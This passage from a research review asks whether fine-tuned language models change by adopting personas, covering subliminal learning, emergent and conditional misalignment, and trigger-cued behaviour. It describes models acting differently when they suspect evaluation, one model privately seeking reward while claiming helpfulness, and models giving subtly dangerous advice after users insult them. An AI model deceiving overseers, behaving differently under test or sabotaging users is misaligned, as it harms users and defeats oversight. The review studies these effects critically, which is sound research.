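The mathematics of training suggests one. Suppose someone makes a teacher by changing a model's parameters slightly, by $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the outputs respond to each parameter. If a student with the original parameters takes one small step of plain gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply by $\Delta$:

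$$\Delta^{\top}\bigl(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\bigr) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any inputs, including requests for numbers, tends to pull the student towards whatever made the teacher different. The argument doesn't apply to a student that starts from different parameters, because it responds to changes differently.

This argument gives the direction of the pull but not its strength. It also doesn't cover the owl experiment directly, because that teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions.

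Blank and colleagues show that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector. They averaged the difference the instruction made to a model's activations to get a direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher model while it wrote numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. The students normally learned a closely aligned direction of their own. Resetting a student's position along this learned direction to its original value removed more than half of the preference.

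So a direction accounts for much of subliminal learning, even though a reader would see no character in the data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) goes further and reports recovering a teacher's steering vector from the data and describing its meaning in words, though the method assumes that the teacher was steered in a particular way.

#### Could the persona account have predicted this?

The strict version of the account, on which fine-tuning is conditioning, does better than the informal rule. Let $h$ be an owl-loving Assistant and $h_0$ the ordinary one, both as the model itself would play them. Since the teacher wrote its lists as $h$, the average evidence that a list provides for $h$ over $h_0$ is

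$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(y \mid x, h)}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x, h)}{P(y \mid x, h_0)}\right] \ge 0$$

This average can't be negative, and it is zero only if both characters would write every list equally often. The lists therefore tend to favour the owl lover, even if no human reader could notice. Another model would play the two characters differently, so the same lists might not favour the owl lover there. Someone could have used this reasoning to predict both the transfer and its failure between models, but only by using the model's probabilities. The account would then lose much of its practical appeal, which is that a person can read the training data and ask who would have written it.

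The process also works without a character. Blank and colleagues steered teachers along random directions, which correspond to no trait, and the students still learned those directions, judging by the students' activations and how well they predicted the teachers' output.

The training method also affects whether students acquire the preference, even when the data are equally good evidence about the speaker. Students trained with plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as the others but did not acquire the preference, though Blank and colleagues cite another group that succeeded with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings. Students whose parameters were all updated did not acquire the preference either.

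Subliminal learning is therefore a problem for the informal persona rule, and for the strict rule it is a special case of something more general. It seems to transfer real preferences. Blank and colleagues point out that a student that has learned to like cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal, which is hard to reconcile with Tan's suggestion that the student has only learned to make one word more prominent.

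### New skills

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do something that no character in the pretraining text could do. The chess puzzles that Donoway and colleagues used in 2025 may be an example, but people write a lot about chess, so it is hard to rule out that the model already had some ability. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues give a clearer example in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They built a small neural network with random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained an Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict its outputs. Before training, only 0.1% of the model's answers had the right format. After five passes through 50,000 examples, its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs.

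Marks and colleagues' account does not cover learning to predict a random network's outputs. They accept that post-training can teach the Assistant new skills, and this skill is not evidence of anyone's values. A new skill would be evidence against their account only if learning it also changed the Assistant's character in a way the training data gave no reason to expect.

The next step of the experiment is more relevant to persona directions. The researchers had the trained model continue lists of words and answer ordinary requests, then removed digits and task-related words from its output. A student model trained on this text learned part of the random function. The researchers then optimised a steering vector directly on the task to see whether one direction could do as well. They repeated the comparison with a second skill, counting letters in a list of words.

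| Test | Student | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random function, ordinary inputs (share of variation explained) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random function, every input raised by 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random function, inputs written as words | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counting, answers from 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counting, answers from 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

(A negative score is worse than always guessing the average.)

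The vector matched the student on the random function's familiar inputs but did much worse on new ones. The student had therefore learned something this vector did not capture. But the researchers added the vector at only one layer and one token, so several vectors together might have done better.

The effect also depended on the training method. The student learned the random function only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word. When it was trained only on the words the teacher generated, it learned the answer format but nothing useful about the function.

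In a further experiment, a teacher model learned to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Student models trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. They also did so for 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training. Fine-tuning can evidently give a model a behavior triggered by a category of prompts, without giving it anything we would naturally call a character.

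### Misalignment that needs a cue

The poisonous-recipe model, which gives harmful answers when the sea or fishing comes up, might have the same kind of habit, or it might have learned a malicious character that appears only in some contexts.

The persona reading comes from Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on these experiments. In an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026), he defends it by arguing that an assistant that writes sneaky code but is otherwise ethical would be too strange, and too rare in the pretraining text, to have much prior probability.

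But an assistant who is kind on land and malicious at sea is at least as strange. A defender can reply that the harmless recipes force the model to accept something strange. Suppose a character poisoned a fifth of all dishes at random. The chance that, in 100 recipes, it would poison exactly the 20 fish dishes and none of the others is

$$0.2^{20} \times 0.8^{80} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

A character who poisons only fish would do it every time. With thousands of recipes, that character would become more probable than a uniformly malicious one, even if its prior probability were very low.

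This reply could have been made before the experiment, but it implies a narrower result than the experiment found. The character who best fits the data poisons fish dishes and does nothing else wrong, yet the trained model also suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked about making money in the maritime industry. A malicious character explains why the harm spread from poison to theft, but not why the cue spread from fish to the sea and no further.

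The same pattern appears when the training data mixes insecure code with harmless conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

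A proponent of the persona account could have predicted some of this, since Marks and colleagues accept that the prompt can affect which version of the Assistant appears. But if the cue works by indicating who is speaking, its meaning should matter, and in one experiment it often didn't.

That experiment used 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all written in a distinctive format. Models trained on them called themselves Hitler when the format appeared, and took on political views that the training data had left out. The persona explanation is strongest here, because no single answer is harmful and only the person they describe together connects them.

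The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests that kept the format but omitted the system prompt, the models rarely called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of the time after ordinary training. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. But some models also called themselves Hitler when given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" or the opposite of the training prompt, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

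Someone who understood that last instruction would not respond by taking on Hitler's persona. The models seem to have learned a trigger that depends partly on wording and brings out a recognisable character. How closely a prompt must match the trigger varies. Models from some training runs never took on the persona in response to the joke prompt, while those from others did so up to 90% of the time. After training with a different system prompt, only very similar wording triggered the persona.

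Conditional misalignment contradicts the idea that fine-tuning gives the Assistant one new character in every context. Marks and colleagues don't claim this, and personas could still explain what the model does once a cue appears. What makes something a cue needs a separate explanation, and similarity to the format of the training data is an obvious candidate.

### Preferences outside the Assistant's voice

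The coin-flip result challenges the strict account more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always avoided the outcome that led to a poisoning request. Marks and colleagues built their 50 versions of the coin flip from five tasks Claude likes and five it dislikes, and assigned each kind to heads in half of the versions, so a simple bias towards "heads" can't explain the pattern.

Marks and colleagues accept that the result counts against the view that a chat model only predicts text. They offer three explanations:

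- The model itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's.
- The model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- The Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the model writes, including other people's words.

Under the third explanation, called persona leakage, the Assistant is still the only source of goals. Harmful fine-tuning also shifted many other roles in the same direction as the Assistant, which gives this explanation some indirect support. But leakage makes the persona account harder to test, because a report of a fair coin would have fit the account even better. It would have shown that the Assistant's preferences stayed with the Assistant.

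The result may reflect learned avoidance rather than a preference. Developers train models heavily against producing dangerous material, and a model might have learned to avoid any text that leads towards it. Using two harmless tasks, one that Claude enjoys and one that it finds tedious, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Evans also thinks that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through personas. He considers reward hacking a possible exception, because a drive to maximise reward in training may not be fully part of the Assistant's character. He describes a model trained by Anthropic that reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it aimed to be helpful. On its own, this behaviour seems consistent with the persona of an ordinary liar, which is common in fiction. The evidence against a purely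 persona-based account would be much stronger if the model kept pursuing reward whichever character it was playing.

### Latents that appear only after post-training

Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and Minder and colleagues (2025) found evidence of latents specific to chat models, many of them related to refusals or chat formatting. Minder and colleagues estimated that these make up less than 1% of all latents.

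The low percentage fits the view that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, but it doesn't measure how much behaviour depends on the new latents. In an autoencoder with 100,000 latents, 1% would still be 1,000 latents. A latent that detects the start of the Assistant's turn could be active in every conversation, while thousands of others respond only to rare subjects.

Evidence about persona directions is more favourable to the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Marks and colleagues describe the "Assistant Axis" of Lu and colleagues (2025), a direction that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters. The axis also exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

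New latents contradict only the claim that post-training adds nothing. They could still belong to a persona, since a character can learn when to refuse. Marks and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the new latents extend the Assistant or represent something learned from scratch. Until someone can, the low percentage of new latents doesn't support the persona account, and their existence is only weak evidence against it.

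### How much is left over?

No overall figure seems to exist for how much behavioural change persona directions leave unexplained. The existing figures each cover a single effect and come from different interventions, so we can't average them. For example, resetting one direction left up to half of a subliminally learned preference, while removing Nadaf's persona directions after fine-tuning left 64% of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that three attempts to edit such directions out of a trained model's weights did not remove its disposition to misbehave.

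A large unexplained remainder does not necessarily mean that something other than a persona caused the effect. The researchers may have chosen the wrong direction. Drake and Eberstadt found largely different directions for different datasets. Estimation noise does not explain the differences, because directions estimated from two halves of the same data agreed almost perfectly (a reliability of about 0.98). A single direction would therefore miss much of the effect of such datasets, even if each dataset had taught the model a persona.

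Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a different kind of evidence by showing a pattern that steering fails to reproduce. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

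Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how readily the behaviour spreads. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along the same line.

The slope depended on which layers they trained. For unsafe medical advice spreading to questions about home repairs, it was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. If the rate of unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% on medical questions and started at 16% on home-repair questions, the home-repair rate would reach about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. The slope was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of fields tested for unsafe advice.

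In Qwen2.5-14B, training the early layers spread unsafe behaviour most readily. The persona rule gives no reason to expect this, because the training data suggest the same speaker whichever layers change. Steering doesn't explain it either, since steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers and often very few at the early ones.

A defender of the persona explanation could say that the model represents its character in the middle layers, so training an early layer can change what reaches them, while training the last few layers, which come after them, teaches only a habit of output. This would explain both results for unsafe advice, but the defender would be proposing it after seeing them. It also doesn't easily explain why sycophancy spread almost completely to other fields whether Mukherjee and colleagues trained the first layers or the last.

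## Which shifts get tested and reported

Mukherjee and colleagues measured unsafe advice and a second behaviour that made the unsafe advice harder to explain. If they had reported only the unsafe advice, a persona represented in the middle layers would have seemed to fit all their results. How well an explanation fits therefore depends partly on which results researchers collect and publish.

Psychologists use the term HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along (Kerr, 1998). For example, a team that finds more sarcasm after training a model on insecure code might write that it had expected a sarcastic persona. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the harms that Kerr attributes to the practice. But in a persona study, researchers can choose the character to fit the results, so readers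 need to know whether anyone named it before the test.

### How ordinary choices produce findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulated data with no real effect to measure how much flexible analysis raises the rate of false positives. A researcher who could test two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, as well as their average, would find a significant effect 9.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. One who could also collect more data, control for gender and drop one of three conditions would find one 61% of the time. To show how absurd the results can be, they ran an experiment with 20 students and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger.

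Researchers can end up with a test that depends on their data even if they run only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish a test fixed in advance, $T(y;\varphi)$, from one whose details depend on the data, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ is the set of choices made in analysing it. In the second case, the researcher would have run a different test if the data had looked different. One of their examples is an experiment on extrasensory perception in which students seemed to foresee the position of erotic pictures. If the students had done worse than chance, the researcher could have said that arousal interfered with their foresight.

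Researchers face similar choices in persona studies. Suppose a team expects fine-tuning on insecure code to give a model a bad character. If the model becomes more deceptive but no crueller, the team can report a subversive persona. If it becomes crueller but no more deceptive, the team can report an openly evil one. If it changes only on questions that resemble coding tasks, the team can call the persona conditional. The team runs one sensible test in each case, but none of these results would count against the general hypothesis.

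Researchers have made each of the choices in this table in more than one way.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Traits | Harmfulness alone, or eight separate faults |
| Questions | Eight selected questions, 48 preregistered ones, or 240 unfinished sentences |
| Harm threshold | An alignment score below 30, or below 50 |
| Coherence filter | Drop incoherent answers, or drop whole models |
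| Judge model | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, or two judges averaged |
| Layer | The layer with the strongest result, three layers, or every layer |
| Steering strength | The highest strength that leaves most answers coherent, or a fixed series |
| Training runs | One, two or three random seeds |

Two reasonable options for each of the eight choices would already allow $2^8 = 256$ different analyses. (Choosing a label for a latent adds more.)

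### Testing twenty traits

Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on a model's character, and a team tests 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Traits are usually related, though. A model that scores high on cruelty by chance in one run will probably score high on hostility too. This table assumes that chance variation in scores has the same correlation for every pair of traits, and that the team looks for both increases and decreases.

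| Correlation between traits | Chance of any false finding | Average number of false findings when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Correlation between traits makes false findings rarer, but it also makes them come in groups. At a correlation of 0.8, a team that gets a false finding will typically get four or five, and they will fit together well enough to suggest a name for a persona. This matters for persona explanations because we would also expect a real persona to change several related traits together.

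The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the traits are correlated. The researcher sorts $m$ traits by their $p$-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. These $p$-values are invented:

| Trait | $p$-value | Holm threshold | Counts as a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving users | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
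| Flattery | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Cruelty | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| Boastfulness | 0.030 | – | No |
| Carelessness | 0.200 | – | No |

The correction reduces the number of significant traits from four to two. But if these were the five smallest $p$-values out of 20 traits the team measured, the first threshold would be $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, and no trait would be significant. The correction works only if the team discloses every trait it tested. Simmons and colleagues therefore ask authors to list all the variables they collected and all the conditions they ran, including those that failed.

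### Eight questions or forty-eight

The best-documented effect of selection in this field concerns its best-known figure, the 20% rate of misaligned answers that Betley's team reported for GPT-4o trained on insecure code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), that figure comes from eight questions that the team selected after the fact for "showcasing interesting behavior". On 48 questions that the team had preregistered, the rate was 6%.

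The 20% is therefore the model's rate of misbehavior on some especially revealing questions, and it overstates how often the model misbehaves in general. Selection can't explain the 6%, however, because nobody chose those questions for their results. If the original model's rate on them was near zero, as it was on the selected eight, the effect is real but less than a third the size of the headline figure.

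Most later studies have kept the eight questions, which prevents teams from picking questions to suit their own results. But questions that became popular for bringing out villainous answers may be poor at detecting anything else. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on faulty maths gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, although their deception scores had risen 31% of the way to the maximum. For 21% of pairs of training datasets, the eight questions and the broader set of tests gave different results for which dataset did more damage. Extending the eight questions to 56 reduced the unexplained variation in the models' profiles only from 40.5% to 35.8%.

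### Thresholds and judges

An answer counts as misaligned when its score out of 100 falls below a threshold. Moving that threshold can change the misalignment rate a good deal without changing the direction of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a further round of training reduced misalignment, and recalculated the results with thresholds from 20 to 40. At every threshold, more than 96% of its comparisons agreed on the direction.

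Changing the judge matters most when an effect is small. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used three judges on the same answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed closely on which answers were misaligned ($\kappa = 0.90$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed less well with GPT-4o ($\kappa = 0.76$) and rated fewer answers as misaligned. In one comparison, ratings from the first two judges supported the conclusion that two treatments were equivalent, while Gemini's ratings showed a difference of 0.6 percentage points ($p = 0.030$). A team using only one judge could have reported either result in good faith, depending on which judge it used.

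Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. The two judges that Domingues and colleagues used agreed with each other at $\kappa = 0.80$ but with a human at only about 0.60, averaged over the eight behaviours. For deception, one judge's agreement with the human was 0.44 and the other's was 0.36. This is worrying because deception changed more than any other behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets. The human labels came from one person and covered only about 22 answers per behaviour, so these figures are rough.

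Judges do better when the difference is large and obvious. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful answers in a model's prompt, either as demonstrations of how to reply or as text in a document. It checked the judge against people who didn't know which condition each answer came from. With demonstrations about sport, the people and the judge both found 26.3% of the model's later answers misaligned. With documents, the people found 1.3% and the judge none, leaving a gap between conditions that no plausible choice of judge would remove.

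Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that misalignment research needs stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment or regulatory decisions on it. Domingues and colleagues report that when Gupta's team rescored identical answers with different judges and thresholds, the misalignment rate changed substantially. Tan's team counted scores below 50 as misaligned, while many others use 30, so rates from different studies can be compared only after checking how each study counted.

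### What the coherence filter removes

Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if it also scores above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason, that gibberish can get a low alignment score without being harmful. The filter is sensible for that purpose, because a model that has stopped making sense hasn't adopted any values.

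But dropping incoherent answers also removes evidence that would make the change look less like a new persona. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are fluent and harmful, 50 are fluent and harmless, and 40 make no sense. If the researchers drop the incoherent answers, they will report that about 17% of the rest are misaligned, and their examples of misalignment will all be fluent. Someone who read all 100 answers would probably describe the model as more damaged than malicious.

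The judge's instructions in *Semantic Containment* also list irrelevance as a kind of incoherence, so the filter may remove answers that ignore the question too. If a model answers a question about its wishes with a block of code, the filter could delete that answer, even though it is evidence of a habit learned from the training format.

Losses of this kind are common. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, and by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. They point out that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. They also found that a judge could mistake a good answer for an incoherent one. When a user challenged an earlier answer and the model replied with a single letter, the judge could not interpret the reply without the original question.

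The filter makes it harder to choose between persona selection and accounts based on damage, because it discards much of the evidence of damage. The remedy is to report the shares of harmful, harmless and incoherent answers side by side. This follows Simmons and colleagues, who ask authors to report results with any excluded observations included.

### Different seeds and stopping points

Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random seeds, and trained matching copies on secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared the average alignment of the two versions.

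The insecure version was significantly worse with both seeds in only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. In three others it was significantly worse with just one seed, which was the same seed each time. A team that had used only that seed would have reported the effect in five models, instead of the two it would have reported with the other seed. A non-significant difference may still be real. One model's difference was larger than Qwen3-235B's with the same seed, but too variable to be significant. In GPT-OSS-20B, the version trained on insecure code was the better aligned of the two.

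The results also depended on when training stopped. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps, when Schreiber and Goldstein could not yet detect any misalignment. Someone who tested the model at that point would have concluded that it had learned only to write insecure code.

Repeating only the fine-tuning may still miss important variation that comes from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on each of 150 small models. Results on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in post-training seed. The correlation was 0.811 between models pretrained on the same text with different seeds, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different text.

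So which prompts these models failed on depended more on chance variation in pretraining than on the choice of text, although how often they failed did depend strongly on the text. Jailbreaks aren't personas, so this result may not extend to emergent misalignment. If it does, the pattern of questions on which a model turns malicious may also partly reflect chance. Most persona studies start from a few released models, each from one pretraining run, so repeating the fine-tuning with three seeds would then make that pattern look more reliable than it is.

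### Benign controls and a misleading recovery

A benign control is a copy of the model that researchers fine-tune on similar but harmless data. It shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after bad advice and not after good advice in the same fields, with three seeds for each model. Domingues and colleagues had matched controls for 12 of their 13 datasets, with the same prompts and better answers. For the four behaviours that a judge scored against a reference answer, the average changes were as follows (a negative number means an improvement):

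| Behaviour | Harmful training data | Matched benign data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Making things up | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

These controls make it hard to attribute the changes to fine-tuning alone. We learn less from smaller controls. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports no misaligned answers among 112 from a model trained on good medical advice, but a model that misbehaved 2.6% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing none. The paper also cautions that this test used different prompts from its main experiment. Data that look harmless may also be harmful, as Zhang's team found with popular chemistry answers.

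Even a matched control can differ in unintended ways. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao's team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The original result therefore depended largely on answer length, although it would have been easy to explain it by saying that the safe examples might have restored a decent Assistant persona, for which later bad advice was out of character.

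### What selection cannot explain

Gelman and Loken accept that multiple comparisons are not a huge problem when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. Some effects in this field meet those conditions. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers were 1%, the chance of getting 20 or more in 100 independent answers would be about 2 in $10^{20}$. Testing 20 traits and reporting the most striking one would make that chance at most 20 times larger.

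Independent groups have also found the effect with different questions and judges. Schreiber and Goldstein, who are sceptical about how common it is, reproduced it in GPT-4o on all six of their tests. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 of their other models did worse on the sentence-completion test, but that test includes questions about people's safety, so it partly measures what the training taught. On a separate test of truthfulness, seven of the 12 got worse. Domingues and colleagues chose eight behaviours and reported all eight for every model, including Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed on any. The other seven models all had a positive average change.

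So selective reporting did not create emergent misalignment, though it has probably exaggerated how large and how general the effect is. Which persona best describes the effect is much less certain, because the answer depends on which traits a team measured. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Betley's team asked it open questions about people and AI, and its answers suggested a would-be tyrant. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the largest increase on a test of deception, which suggests a liar. In the open models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code, discrimination rose while the standard questions showed nothing, which suggests a bigot. Some of this disagreement may come from differences between the models. But a team that ran only one of these tests could have explained its result with the matching persona, and would have had no reason to look for the other two.

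## Experiments in which the right character is known beforehand

A researcher who trains a model on insecure code has to guess what character the code suggests, and can change the guess after seeing the results. If the researcher writes the character, it is known beforehand and can't be revised to fit the results. Suppose the training text includes a helper called Nora, who starts talking about bees whenever someone tells her not to do something. Hardly anything else would give a model this habit, so if the model later brings up bees when a user forbids something, we know the habit came from Nora. A habit used this way is a tracer trait. The proposed experiment with John and Sam, who both love the beach but differ in their other tastes, relies on the same idea.

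Such an experiment can fail in ways that are hard to explain away. The model might not pick up the habit at all, or might pick up the habit of a character it shouldn't resemble. But a tracer only shows the source of a trait, not whether the model has become more like Nora or has just learned a rule about bees.

### Characters described in statements

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues used an early version of this design in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's telephone code and Albatross answers incorrectly. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots' answers. The researchers then named one chatbot in a prompt, asked a question and checked whether the model answered as that chatbot would. They call the ability to act on facts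 that appeared in training only as statements "out-of-context reasoning".

After training on 300 copies of each description, the model behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, against 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. Even small models could recall a description when asked about it, but acting on it was harder. It was harder still when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model then had to combine two facts, and the best score was 9%.

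These are averages over seven tasks, so a model can do well on one task and still have a low average. For example, with one wording of the company prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

Marks and colleagues count this experiment as evidence for their account. They argue that a model can learn what the Assistant is like from statements about it as well as from example replies. But the prompt specified which chatbot the model should be, so the model didn't have to infer a character. It also couldn't have selected Pangolin from its pretraining text, because the researchers had just invented it. A model that had merely learned to associate the name with German would pass the same test.

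In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded small models for positive film reviews and gave them a much larger reward for writing in German. A model already trained on text about Pangolin was soon writing in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never obtained the larger reward. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit was no longer limited to the Pangolin character.

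#### Facts about the model itself

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles) to Python code during evaluations but not for ordinary users. Marks and colleagues cite this as another case of learning from statements. In the main experiment, though, Hua's team then trained the model on the best of its own attempts, a method called expert iteration, so the final model had also practised using type hints.

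The team made a simpler version that learned from documents alone. According to the documents, evaluators preferred professional code with type hints, and users preferred simple code. An assistant who believed this and wanted to please everyone would adjust its style without any change of character.

The strength of the habit also varied between models. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams stopped two such models from mentioning that they might be under evaluation, then compared their use of type hints in evaluation and deployment. The gap was 7.0% in the original kind of model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

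An experiment can avoid the problem of pleasing the evaluator by using a trait that nobody would want for its own sake. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses documents about the X100, a fictional series of models that output a marker whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. The researchers generated up to 30,000 documents for each fact and trained an Alibaba model on them. The model then produced the marker when it considered a prompt to be a test. The documents had evidently added a new trait, which Marks and colleagues accept that training can do, but adding a trait isn't the same as choosing a character the model already knew.

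### A period and a person

The experiments by Betley's team with archaic bird names and Hitler's biography come closer to selection, because the pretraining data covered both the 19th century and Hitler. The researchers also knew the right answer. Unlike with insecure code, anyone can check the model's claims about the number of US states against a date, or its political views against Hitler's.

The biography is the better test of character because the model supplied Hitler's politics from what it already knew of him, as the persona-selection account would lead us to expect. But the biographical answers identify one man far more precisely than ordinary fine-tuning data identify anyone. The experiment shows that a model can recognise a character from scattered clues, but it leaves open how often this happens when the clues are vague.

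### Stories about other people

In all of these experiments, the training text either describes the model's character or speaks in its voice. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from Owain Evans's group, Truthful AI, instead uses stories about human characters who have no connection with the Assistant. The researchers had a language model write a dialogue between two people and then add narration. They fine-tuned other models on requests for a story that didn't mention the trait under study, with the finished story as the reply.

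#### Sabotage after an insult

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable person gives good advice to someone who asks for help. Depending on the copy, none, 100 or 2,000 of the stories contained sabotage, in which the person asking becomes insulting and the helper then stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then had another model play a user seeking advice on subjects such as medicine, home safety and mortgages, none of which appeared in the stories in that form.

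With 100 sabotage stories in its training data, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The rate after an insult was 0.9% for models trained only on benign stories and 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1. In one test, the model trained on sabotage stories first gave cautious advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted the model.

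Some of this may not be revenge. A user who insults the Assistant may seem to be rejecting its advice, and the Assistant may back down to please them. The benign stories control for the original model's tendency to do this, but the sabotage stories could have strengthened it. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages. A user mentions a past allergic reaction to a painkiller, asks about Thai food and insults the Assistant's writing style. The user then asks which of two painkillers to take, one of which is closely related to the drug that caused the reaction.

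In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000 sabotage stories, it did so 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence that so few stories taught GPT-4.1 to retaliate. The evidence is better for Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, which recommended the dangerous option 3.2% to 21.5% of the time after 100 sabotage stories. But in the painkiller scenario, a copy of Kimi trained only on benign stories also recommended the dangerous option 12.6% of the time.

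The model may also have been responding to capital letters rather than to rudeness. The prompt for the sabotage stories asked for at least one sentence in capitals when the character became rude, and the insults in both tests contained capitals too. Testing the model with a polite message that has a sentence in capitals would help separate the two. Capitals can't explain the harmful advice itself, though, because the model had to work out what would be harmful in each new situation.

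#### Preferences shown through body language

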